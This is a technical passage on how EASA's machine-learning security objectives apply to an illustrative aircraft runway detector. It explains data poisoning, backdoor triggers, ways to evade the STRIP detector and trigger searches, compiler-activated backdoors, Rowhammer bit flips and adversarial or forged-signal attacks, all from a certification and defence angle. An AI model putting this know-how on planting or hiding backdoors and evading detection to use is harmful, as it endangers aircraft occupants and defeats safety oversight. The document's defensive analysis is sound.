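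IS-02 requires a documented approach to mitigating the identified risks. EASA suggests adding security controls specific to machine learning to existing ones. For these controls, it refers to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a December 2021 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, instead of compiling its own catalogue. EASA observes that some of ENISA's controls appear to be in line with learning assurance objectives. An applicant might therefore use the same work, such as a check of the training labels, for both security and learning assurance. This is reasonable if the check can find a few malicious labels as well as ordinary mistakes.

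IS-03 requires the applicant to validate and verify that the controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The applicant can do this at any verification step in development. EASA's examples are the STRIP technique, which can check for poisoning before the model enters service, and the adversarial tests under LM-13 for evasion. EASA gives no example for oracle attacks.

ENISA's report also supplies a list of threats for use under IS-01 and the names of the threats that EASA places along the life cycle. The shared vocabulary should help aviation companies communicate with security specialists from other fields. But the report is not specific to aviation, so applicants must still work out what each threat means for an aircraft.

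### Security in the organisation

EASA's data requirements under DA-04 cover corruption in general, but for deliberate corruption EASA refers applicants to its guidance for organisations. In provision ORG-02, EASA asks organisations to continuously assess the security risks in designing, producing and operating a machine learning application, in preparation for Part-IS. Its suggested scenarios include unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test sets. If the detector's developers secured only the training photographs, an intruder could still alter the test photographs and hide a weakness that the developers would otherwise have found.

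ORG-02 also covers denial of service. An attacker might send data in a format that the model cannot read, or construct a "sponge example", an input that takes unusually long to process. The detector's network performs nearly the same operations for every image, so its running time should hardly change. The software around it may be more vulnerable. If that software had to compare hundreds of possible runways in one image, the display might lag behind the aircraft.

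Provision ORG-05 adds a channel through which suppliers, users and other outsiders can report possible vulnerabilities. A researcher with no contract with the detector's manufacturer could use it to report an attack found on a similar network.

### Changes between the issues

The security objectives became more detailed between 2021 and 2024:

| | Issue 01, December 2021 | Draft, February 2023 | Issue 02, March 2024 |
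|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | IS-01 and IS-02 | IS-01 to IS-03 | IS-01 to IS-03 |
| Threats suggested under IS-01 | Poisoning and adversarial attacks | Evasion and oracle attacks | Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks |
| Use of ENISA's report in the objectives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examples of how to verify the controls | None under the objectives | None under IS-03 | STRIP and adversarial tests |
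| Instruction to send EASA the list of scenarios | Yes, as soon as practical | No | No |

IS-03 made verification a separate objective, so an applicant now has to show specifically that its machine learning controls work. In Issue 01, EASA had already listed verification among the key aspects of the process and called for analysis, robustness testing and reviews.

Issue 02 is looser in other respects. It changes "should" to "could" in the text on whether the applicant addresses the listed threats, and it drops the instruction to send EASA the list of scenarios early. The omission probably makes little difference in a well-run project, because the applicant and the authority already agree on a plan under DO-326A. But early agreement on the scenarios is especially useful for machine learning, since adding an attack later may require new data and retraining.

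### How strictly the objectives apply

EASA adjusts most objectives to the assurance level and the AI level. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant must meet an objective with independent checking, must meet it without independent checking, or may choose whether to meet it. EASA applies a further scale to IS-01 to IS-03, based on the security assurance level (SAL). In the most lenient category of that scale, the applicant negotiates with the authority instead of choosing alone.

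The SAL scale matters for systems such as the maintenance gateway, which is DAL D but has a filter that needs SAL 3. If the filter were a neural network, its security objectives would depend on the SAL and its learning assurance objectives on the DAL. The applicant might therefore have to prove that the network stops attacks while having less evidence of how well it generalises. Raising the network's DAL would help by requiring more of that evidence.

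EASA excludes items at DAL A and B for now because operational experience is limited and it has not yet found methods to suggest for some of the harder objectives at these levels. Models that learn from unlabelled data are limited to DAL D, partly because it is harder to establish how well they generalise.

EASA's ban on lowering the assurance level of an item inside the constituent appears to conflict with the two-network runway sign classifier by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues. In Issue 01, EASA had advised that the parts without machine learning should generally get the higher level when levels differ within an architecture. A manufacturer seeking EASA approval for a level C runway detector would now have to develop each network to level C.

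The limit on DALs reduces the harm an attacker can do through a network but does not strictly cap it. A DAL reflects the effect of a failure, and the detector's level C depends on the pilot having other guidance to compare with its output. An attacker who also falsified that guidance could cause a worse outcome than was assumed in the safety assessment.

### Failing safely and securely

EASA states that "no commonly recognised protection measures" have proved effective in all cases. It also expects the initial protection of a machine learning application to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. The runway detector's protection could degrade whenever someone publishes a better attack.

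The agency concludes that designers should make these systems resilient and able to fail safely and securely under an unforeseen attack. For the detector, failing safely would usually mean blanking the display instead of showing a false runway. Other objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-07) support this by requiring the system to monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence. But such monitors may miss an adversarial image that resembles normal data and produces a confident answer. Attackers could also trigger the monitors to blank the display at a critical moment.

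Failing securely means that the response to an attack does not create another weakness, such as a return to an old, vulnerable weight file.

An applicant that cannot fully meet EASA's explainability and learning assurance objectives may add a layer called AI safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup or a control that lets the pilot turn the function off. EASA does not allow this layer to make up for gaps in the safety assessment, the security objectives or the ethics assessment. For example, the detector's manufacturer could not skip the study of poisoning by giving the pilot an off switch, since a pilot who trusts the display has no reason to turn the detector off.

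The same monitor may still count as a security control under IS-02 if the applicant has analysed the attack and shown under IS-03 that the monitor stops it. For learning assurance, an applicant may meet LM-13 partially and supplement it with a monitor, but EASA also points to LM-13 for evidence against evasion under IS-03. If that evidence is incomplete, the applicant has to test whether an adversarial input can get past both the network and the monitor.

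### The detector's threats and objectives

The following table shows how the detector's manufacturer might apply the objectives. Most of the measures and tests are illustrative. The table includes model tampering, which EASA's suggestions for IS-01 do not list separately, and denial of service, which comes from ORG-02.

| Threat | IS-01: risk | IS-02: mitigation | IS-03: evidence | Related learning assurance objectives |
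|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A marking or projected image near the runway shifts the displayed position | Train on adversarial images; compare the result with other guidance and blank the display if they disagree | Search for successful attacks on the complete system, including the comparison | LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 |
| Poisoning | An intruder in a labelling account moves runway corners | Restrict and log label changes; have another company label the test set | Plant false labels and see whether inspectors find them; examine the trained model with STRIP or a similar technique | DA-04, DM-02-SL, DM-07, LM-11, CM-01 |
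| Oracle attack | Someone studies a spare unit on a workbench to prepare an evasion attack | Control spare units; remove unnecessary detail from the maintenance port's output | Let testers study a unit and see whether this helps them to mislead the detector | None directly; LM-13 covers the attack that might follow |
| Model tampering | Someone replaces the weight file on a mechanic's laptop | Check the signature and version on the aircraft | Try to load altered, unsigned and outdated files | IMP-06 and IMP-08 before release; CM-01 |
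| Denial of service | A difficult scene or malformed image delays the display | Check the image format; limit computing time; blank the display after a delay | Measure the delay with inputs built to cause the longest one | IMP-01, which covers latency and worst-case running time |

For evasion attacks, testing the complete system can give a different result from testing the network alone. A filter that averages positions over several images may remove a brief error but let a steady one through. Testers therefore need an attack that lasts for a realistic part of the approach.

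Of the threats in the table, oracle attacks have the weakest connection to learning assurance. A network that generalises well, withstands fog and has perfect records can still reveal its behaviour to anyone who can query it. Protection depends mostly on controlling who can obtain a unit, which is difficult after an airline sells an old aircraft for parts.

### Objectives without pass marks

Most of the objectives name an activity without setting the result the applicant must achieve. Under LM-02, EASA leaves the acceptable levels of robustness and stability to the applicant. LM-13 requires the applicant to verify and document robustness but does not specify the number of attacks, the size of perturbation or the tolerable error. IS-03 refers to an acceptable level of risk, which EASA takes from the certification rules for the product. Those rules concern the risk to the aircraft, so the applicant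 must still work out what they mean for a network's response to an altered image.

As with refutation, the lack of criteria could lead to very different evidence. Suppose two manufacturers each use an automated search to attack the detector, starting from randomly chosen photographs, and neither finds a successful attack. If one makes 10 attempts, the search's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the other makes 1,000, that limit falls to 0.3%. Both could report testing for robustness and finding no failures. Even the 0.3% limit applies only to that search method, and a better one might succeed often.

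There are good reasons not to set numbers yet. EASA points out that acceptable levels generally depend on the use case. A five-metre shift in the displayed runway matters more just before touchdown than several kilometres away. A fixed perturbation size could also encourage developers to defend against exactly that size, and might be obsolete before the first product entered service. The agency expects research projects, industry standards and certification experience to make the suggested methods more precise. Until then, it can agree on criteria with each applicant through a certification review item.

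These arguments justify leaving the numbers open, but EASA could still require every applicant to report the same information about its tests, including the attacker's assumed access and knowledge, the attack methods, the number of attempts, and the error that counts as a failure. Applicants could choose different values for different systems, and the agency could compare their evidence without deciding in advance how robust a runway detector must be.

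## Poisoned training data and tampered models: the evidence

EASA expects the runway detector's manufacturer to reduce the risks from poisoning and tampering (IS-02) and to verify that its controls work (IS-03). This is harder if the attacker acts before the developer signs the weight file, because the attacker can cause the developer to sign a network that passes every accuracy test and later fails on command. After signing, ordinary security techniques detect most changes to the file.

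### Ways to poison a runway data set

The simplest way is to change labels. Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, used a public collection called LARD, whose training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, or about 450 per runway. Suppose an intruder moves the runway corners 20 metres to the left in 450 of these images. If the intruder picks the images at random, the damage is small. A network that minimises squared error learns roughly the average label for images it can't tell apart, and the average moves by only

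(450 / 14,433) × 20 m ≈ 0.6 m

But if all 450 images show the same runway, the network may learn the full 20-metre error there and remain accurate everywhere else. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as targeted poisoning, distinct from poisoning that makes a model generally useless.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the photographs but leaves their labels correct. Relabelling a sample of photographs, the developer's main inspection method, would not reveal the attack. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an earlier attack of this type that makes objects disappear from a detector's output.

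A backdoor makes a network give the output the attacker chose when a trigger, such as a pattern or an object, appears in the image. Otherwise, the network behaves normally. The detector might work on every approach except those where a certain sign stands beside the runway.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists interception of the data while a company is collecting it. An attacker may not need a labelling account to do this, so the detector's developer should authenticate the transfer of photographs as well as control who can edit them.

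### Backdoor experiments, from digits to runways

In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a network, BadNets, to misclassify handwritten digits that had a small square in the corner. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time without reducing accuracy on normal digits. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes this early work and reports a similar experiment, in which 600 of 50,000 training digits were stamped with a square and labelled as sevens. The resulting network classified 99.86% of stamped digits as sevens. It classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, slightly more than a network trained without poisoned data.

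Those networks only classify images, but a runway detector must also locate the runway, so object detectors are a closer comparison. *BadDet+* (2026) traces backdoors in object detectors to a 2022 study, BadDet, whose attacks included making false objects appear and real ones vanish. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) reports reducing a standard object-detection score by 70.0% and 84.5% in two cases, on detectors that included the widely used YOLOv5 and YOLOv7.

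Many of these triggers exist only as edits to a digital image, and an attacker on the ground can't edit what the aircraft's camera records. According to *BadDet+*, Doan and colleagues found that synthetic triggers work poorly on physical objects such as traffic signs, and improved their attack by training on photographs of real triggers. Other researchers have used ordinary objects from the start, such as the T-shirts, Post-it notes and exercise balls listed in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Ordinary objects can be weaker triggers, however. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 16 planted triggers. Patches added to the image worked in 92% to 98% of cases, but everyday objects such as a fork or a potted plant worked in about 18% to 43%.

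Distance makes a physical trigger harder to use against an aircraft. If the detector's camera takes images 2,448 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, an object one metre across covers about one pixel at two kilometres and 11 pixels at 200 metres. A small sign could work only near the end of the approach, although that is when a false position is most dangerous. The view also changes as the aircraft descends. *DETOUR* (2026) compares attacks by whether the trigger works anywhere in the image and whether it works from several viewing angles. A runway attack would probably need a trigger that does both.

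The nearest road equivalent is lane detection. Li, Angelov and colleagues consider lanes and runways so similar that they first trained their runway model on 35,000 road images. They then froze the original weights and trained only a small set of additional ones. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) shows that an attacker can poison lane data with natural-looking triggers and achieve a high success rate. If a developer reuses a poisoned road model in the same way, a backdoor in the frozen weights might survive.

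There is less evidence for images taken from aircraft or satellites. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) credits Brewer and colleagues with the first backdoor tests on satellite images, and Dräger and colleagues with a later version with invisible triggers. Li, Angelov and colleagues name poisoned data as a threat to runway detection, but they test only adversarial inputs. Nobody appears to have published a poisoning test on a runway detector, so an applicant would have to rely on results from other kinds of images or run its own test.

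### Why test accuracy misses a backdoor

If a fraction q of the test images contain the trigger, the measured accuracy is

A = (1 − q) · a + q · b

where a is the accuracy on ordinary images and b the accuracy on images with the trigger. A backdoor leaves a almost unchanged and pushes b towards zero. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, so q is normally zero and b has no effect on the result.

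Test images are unlikely to include the trigger by chance. If it occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary scenes, a set of 20,000 test images has an 18% chance of containing it. Even then, one wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points. Covering the whole ODD does not solve the problem either, because its parameters describe distance, brightness and weather, not whether a blue van is parked near the threshold.

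A backdoor can still lower a network's accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 88.27% to 87.23%. They could measure the drop because they had also trained a clean network. The detector's developer would have only the poisoned network, and 87% would look normal.

### How STRIP works

STRIP, the check that EASA gives as an example for poisoning, relies on the fact that a typical backdoor trigger works in any picture, so it should also work when another picture is laid over it. Gao and colleagues blend an incoming image with N randomly chosen clean images and give all N mixtures to the network. If the incoming image is clean, the predictions vary with the picture blended in, but if it contains a trigger, the network keeps giving the answer the attacker chose.

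Entropy measures this variation. For the n-th mixture, the network assigns a probability yᵢ to each of M classes, and the entropy is

Hₙ = − Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

A network that is certain of one class gives zero. One that divides its confidence equally between two classes gives 1, and equally between ten gives about 3.3. STRIP averages over the mixtures,

H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ

and raises an alarm if H is below a threshold. The user sets the threshold from clean images alone, by accepting a certain rate of false alarms. For a 1% rate and normally distributed entropy, it is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

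Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each of five cases, with N = 100. These are the results at a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Images | Trigger | Mean entropy, clean images | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits | Heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
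| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The method is also fairly fast. For traffic signs, ten mixtures were enough, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for the original prediction.

### Applying STRIP to the runway detector

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP to examine inputs while a system is operating, but EASA suggests using it before the model enters service. At that stage the developer usually has no images containing the trigger, and clean images produce normal results even if the network has a backdoor.

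An important exception is when a supplier delivered poisoned photographs, because these are still in the developer's training set. After training, the developer could run STRIP on the whole set. If 500 of 100,000 photographs were poisoned, then at the error rates in most rows of the table, STRIP would flag all 500 and about 995 clean ones. People could inspect these roughly 1,500 photographs, but they would still have to recognise what was wrong with the third that were poisoned. This doesn't work for a network that another company trained, because that company would be unlikely to hand over its poisoned data.

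Using STRIP in flight avoids the problem of missing triggers but can cause frequent false alarms. At ten images per second, a 1% false alarm rate means a false alarm about every ten seconds. The detector would therefore have to wait for several alarms in a row before blanking the display, and the delay would help the attacker.

The runway detector also outputs corner positions instead of classes, so the entropy formula doesn't directly apply. The developer could measure how much the corners move between mixtures, but a backdoor might shift the true position by 20 metres rather than always report the same position. The output would still depend on the picture, and the low variation that STRIP tests for might never occur. Blending two runway images also produces a picture with two runways, so even a clean network's response is hard to predict. An applicant can't apply the published error rates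 to this detector and would need new experiments to support IS-03.

### Attacks that defeat STRIP

An attacker who knows about STRIP can design around it. Gao and colleagues identified one such attack themselves, a trigger that works only on certain classes. In their test, the trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes but on less than 20% of images from two others. The defender can't set a reliable threshold for this attack without triggered samples, a problem Gao and colleagues left to future work. A runway backdoor that works only at one airport would be similar.

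They also trained a network to give varied answers when a triggered image was blended with others. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped. This version was still detectable because the entropy of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed this sign by matching the two distributions more closely, so a threshold no longer separated them.

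*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a backdoor built into the network's structure as well as its weights. STRIP, a backdoor detection method, flagged none of 20 triggered images, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it would catch fewer than 14% of such images. A developer who downloads a network design and trains it on clean photographs could still be exposed to this attack.

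STRIP is therefore reasonable evidence against simple triggers that work on any image. An applicant whose risk assessment includes attackers familiar with research published since 2019 needs additional evidence.

### Searching the network for triggers

Developers can also examine the trained network directly. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to develop such methods. Research teams submitted detection software, and evaluators ran it on clean and backdoored networks that the teams had not seen.

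Two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and with a reference set of similar networks. Trigger inversion works backwards from the network to find an input change that produces the suspicious behaviour. It needs more computing time but was arguably the most successful method in the programme, and it gives the developer a reconstructed trigger to inspect. That trigger isn't always recognisable. When evaluators showed 100 people the triggers one tool had recovered, with eight possible descriptions for each, 92% correctly identified a clownfish but only 5% identified an elephant-skin texture.

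Reese and colleagues report that detection software easily became too specialised for the networks used to develop it. In one language-model round, four teams' tools separated clean from backdoored models perfectly when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators then tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of the four tools did little better than guessing. In another language-model round, weaker triggers made almost no difference. An applicant can't assume that a tool with a good record on one type of network will work on a runway detector.

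The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A network may learn from its data to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a backdoor. These natural triggers caused false alarms in the competition, but finding them is useful to an aircraft manufacturer. If a runway detector relies on approach lights to recognise a runway, its developer needs to know, whether or not anyone intended it.

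The evaluators' method could help with IS-03. The developer would train some clean detectors and some with backdoors, then ask a separate team to tell them apart. If the team found all of 60 backdoored detectors, the true miss rate for triggers like the planted ones would be at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. The developer would also need to count false alarms on the clean detectors, because a team could find all 60 by flagging every detector.

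A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance. For the runway detector, it would be safer to discard the network, find the source of the poisoning, and train a new one.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better search tools may still miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can create certain backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper gives two kinds of construction for such backdoors.

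One construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. The altered classifier reads fine details of each input as a message with a signature, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Even someone who had seen several inputs that trigger the change couldn't make a new one. However, the change isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

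The other construction remains hidden even from a person with the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start it. Distinguishing the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. They left open whether it extends to other popular training methods, such as those for the deep networks used in vision.

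For an applicant, the result matters most when another company trains the network. The network could then contain a backdoor even if every available detection tool found none. The result is much less relevant when a supplier delivers false labels to an honest developer. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

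IS-03 can still be met when a hidden backdoor is possible, because EASA asks for an acceptable risk, not proof that no backdoor exists. That possibility does change which evidence is convincing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed computation. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The detector's manufacturer could more easily train the network on its own servers, generate the random numbers there, and restrict who can change them. Briefly retraining a purchased network is less reliable, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, unless the trainer knew about the noise and prepared for it.

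### Changes to the finished model

After training, an attacker can replace the weight file or exploit its conversion into the inference model. The signature check on the aircraft protects against the first attack unless the attacker has the signing key.

Conversion is harder to protect. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave harmlessly until a compiler translates them for the target hardware. The attack exploits the tiny numerical differences that normal compilation introduces, so it doesn't require a malicious compiler. In tests on six models, three compilers and two hardware configurations, the trigger worked every time after compilation, and behaviour on clean inputs did not change. Compilation differences also produced natural triggers in 31 of 100 existing models.

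This attack weakens two of the detector developer's checks. Searching the trained model for a backdoor finds nothing, because the backdoor isn't active until the model is converted. Comparing the trained and inference models, as EASA asks, also finds nothing if the developer uses only ordinary images. A fingerprint of the compiler confirms that nobody has changed it, but the attack works with the genuine compiler. The developer therefore needs to search the converted model for triggers, preferably on the target hardware. The risk is greatest for a purchased network, since the attacker has to prepare the model before conversion.

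### Bit flips in memory

An attacker can also change the weights after the aircraft has loaded a genuine file. Computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits change, even though the program never writes to them. The network then uses the corrupted copy in memory while the file on disk remains intact, as *BitHydra* (2025) explains.

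Changing a few bits in a neural network's weights can damage it or plant a backdoor. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) damaged five image-recognition networks on a graphics processor by flipping one bit in each. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with one flip. Both attacks changed weights stored at fairly high precision, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports a one-flip backdoor for networks stored at lower precision. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) needed more flips but no knowledge of the weights.

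| Study | Bits changed | Effect | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 | Accuracy fell by 56% to 80% | Runs programs on the same graphics processor; memory error correction is off |
| Li, Meng and colleagues | 1 | Trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average; clean accuracy fell by 0.06% | Knows the weights; runs a program on the same machine |
| Abumandour and colleagues | 24 or fewer (median of successful runs) | Ten models fell to the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer | Knows the network's structure; runs a program on the same machine |

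The figure of 24 is for an attacker who can place the flips as intended. Under that assumption, at least 81.5% of runs succeeded for each model. Abumandour and colleagues also attacked a real computer whose memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer. The median attack there reduced one image network's accuracy from 96% to 21%.

They also explain why so few bits matter. Engineers usually store most weights in 8 bits but keep a few values, such as the biases b in each layer, in 32 bits. If s is the size of one step, flipping bit k of such a value changes it by

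± s · 2ᵏ

so a flip in bit 30 moves it by about a billion steps. In an 8-bit weight, the largest possible change is 128 steps. For one network, a random flip in the high-precision values typically cost 75 percentage points of accuracy, while one in the 8-bit weights typically cost nothing. The 8-bit weights held more than 90% of the bits in every image network tested. An engineer who simulated random radiation damage to the runway detector would therefore mostly see harmless flips and might wrongly conclude that it could withstand a deliberate attack.

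All three attacks in the table require a hostile program on the same machine. The detector's computer should accept only signed software, so running such a program there is much harder than on a shared cloud server. The risk is higher if the detector shares memory chips with less protected applications. Partitioning alone may not stop the attack, because Rowhammer depends on the physical distance between memory rows. Lin and colleagues used a workstation graphics card, and Abumandour and colleagues used an Intel processor, so their success rates don't apply directly to avionics.

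Error-correcting memory typically repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two. It would counter many single flips, though *BitHydra* cites Rowhammer attacks that succeeded despite common forms of error correction. The detector can also recompute the fingerprint of its weights periodically. At 100 megabytes per second, a five-megabyte file takes 0.05 seconds, so a check every second would be feasible. The check must read the copy of the weights that the network is using. It must also cover the program, because Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, disabled networks by flipping one bit in the code that runs them.

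Abumandour and colleagues tested a defence that compares the main network's outputs with those of a smaller one. After their attack, it flagged more than 96% of inputs but couldn't restore the correct outputs. That may be enough for an advisory display, which can go blank when an input is flagged. The defence would be less useful against a backdoor planted by a bit flip, because the two models' outputs would probably match until the trigger appeared.

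### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows only that the weight file is the one the developer approved. If the training data was poisoned, the developer signs the resulting network without knowing about the poisoning. A longer key or a stronger signature method would not help, because the signature is genuine.

The developer can extend protection to earlier steps by recording a fingerprint at each one and signing the records. The table shows which additional controls could reveal each change.

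| Change | Is the weight file's signature still valid? | Control that could reveal it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels from the supplier | Yes | Independent labelling by a second company | Altered pictures with correct labels |
| Photographs altered after delivery | Yes | Fingerprint of each delivery | Changes before delivery |
| Trained model replaced before conversion | Yes | Fingerprint recorded at the end of training | A dishonest trainer |
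| Backdoor activated by conversion | Yes | Trigger search on the converted model | Unfamiliar kinds of trigger |
| Weight file replaced after signing | No | Signature and version check on the aircraft | A stolen signing key |
| Bits flipped in memory | Yes, for the stored file | Error correction and repeated fingerprint checks | Flips between two checks |

None of these fingerprints shows that the data were correct to begin with. For most image collections, only another person can judge that. Runway images allow a better check because surveyors have measured where the runways are. If the developer knows the camera's position and orientation for each photograph, it can calculate where the runway's corners should appear and compare them with the labels.

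With the camera described above, moving a corner 20 metres sideways at a distance of one kilometre shifts it by about 42 pixels in the image. An error of half a degree in the camera's recorded direction would explain only about 18 pixels, so the false label would stand out. Moving the corner five metres shifts it by about 11 pixels, which could pass as a measurement error. To detect the smaller change, the developer would need more accurate records of the camera's direction from someone other than the supplier of the labels.

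## Adversarial inputs to airborne machine learning: the evidence

An attacker who can't reach the training data, the signing key or the aircraft's memory may still be able to choose what the runway detector's camera sees. Recent experiments show that banking the aircraft and changing the light can be enough to defeat a landing system. Researchers can now prove useful properties of very small networks, but their proofs for image networks cover only tiny changes to the image. It is also unclear which standards cover an attack such as a pattern painted beside a runway, because a manufacturer could read the safety standards as leaving it to the security standards, and vice versa.

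### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input violates EASA's stability condition. If x is a genuine image and x′ an altered image of the same scene, x′ is adversarial when

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ and ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ > ε

where f gives the position of the runway, δ limits the change to the image, and ε is the largest harmless error. The runway itself hasn't moved, so the correct answer is the same for both images. For a classifier, the second condition becomes a change of class.

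The change to an image can be measured in several ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L₀ is the number of changed pixels. Faint noise over the whole image is small in L∞, while a sticker is small in L₀ but can be large in L∞ and L₂.

Faint changes can have a large effect because they add up. Close to x, the network behaves roughly like

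f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + Σ gᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ, the gradient, is how far the displayed runway moves for each shade of change in that pixel. Suppose every gᵢ has a size of 0.1 millimetres and the image has 512 × 512 pixels, or 262,144. If camera noise moves each pixel up or down by one shade at random, most of the effects cancel and the runway typically shifts by about 5 centimetres. If an attacker chooses the direction for each pixel, all the effects point the same way and the runway shifts by 26 metres. A test with simulated camera noise, as EASA suggests for objective LM-12, would show an almost perfectly stable detector.

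### White-box and oracle attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate the gradient exactly. Vassilev and colleagues describe two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in the harmful direction, as in the example above. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back within the limit δ after each one.

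An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient through an oracle attack on a spare unit. The simplest way is to brighten one pixel, darken it, and compare the outputs:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ selects pixel i and h is a small change. At ten images per second, two queries for each pixel would take about 15 hours. Better methods change many pixels at once. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take less than two minutes at this rate.

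Such attacks are easier when the model reveals a numerical score rather than only its final decision. The runway detector displays a position, so the attacker can see whether a change to the image shifted that position slightly in the desired direction. Rounding the displayed position would hide some of this information, but decision-based attacks can still work because they use only the final answer and search along the boundary where it changes.

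Some attackers need no access to the detector. Networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, so an adversarial input built for one may also work on another. An attacker could train a substitute network on public runway images, carry out a white-box attack on it, and use the resulting input against the real detector.

Like a physical backdoor trigger, a pattern on the ground has to survive printing or painting and work from changing distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore optimise it over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. They look for the pattern p that maximises the average over v of

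‖f(A(x, p, v)) − f(A(x, 0, v))‖

where v is a set of viewing conditions, A produces the camera's image of the scene with the pattern in it, and 0 means no pattern.

### Forged radio signals

Some aircraft sensors already accept false information from outside the aircraft. The instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to the runway with radio beams that carry two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. The receiver measures both tones at equal strength when the aircraft is on the correct path, and a needle in the cockpit shows any difference when it strays. A conventional receiver can't check who sent the tones, so an attacker with a sufficiently strong transmitter could centre the needle while the aircraft is off to one side.

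The collision-avoidance system TCAS II has a similar weakness. It interrogates nearby aircraft by radio and calculates their distance from how long their replies take to arrive. A forged reply can therefore make it detect an aircraft that isn't there. Researchers have forged both landing and collision-avoidance signals in laboratories.

These attacks fit RTCA's definition of IUEI, which includes forged data. A forged radio signal works even though the receiver measures it correctly, whereas an adversarial image works by causing the model to make a mistake. A person looking at the same image would still see the runway in the right place.

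### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS X is a newer family of collision-avoidance systems. Its ACAS Xa version is meant to replace TCAS II, while ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise horizontal turns. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that both versions score every possible advisory for the current situation and select the best. Researchers proposed neural networks to make the system smaller. A wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the other aircraft.

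The research version of ACAS Xu has become a standard test for verification tools. *Prophecy* (2025) lists its inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two select one of 45 networks, which advises either clear of conflict or a weak or strong turn to either side. Each network has only 300 neurons. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties that the networks should satisfy. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise clear of conflict.

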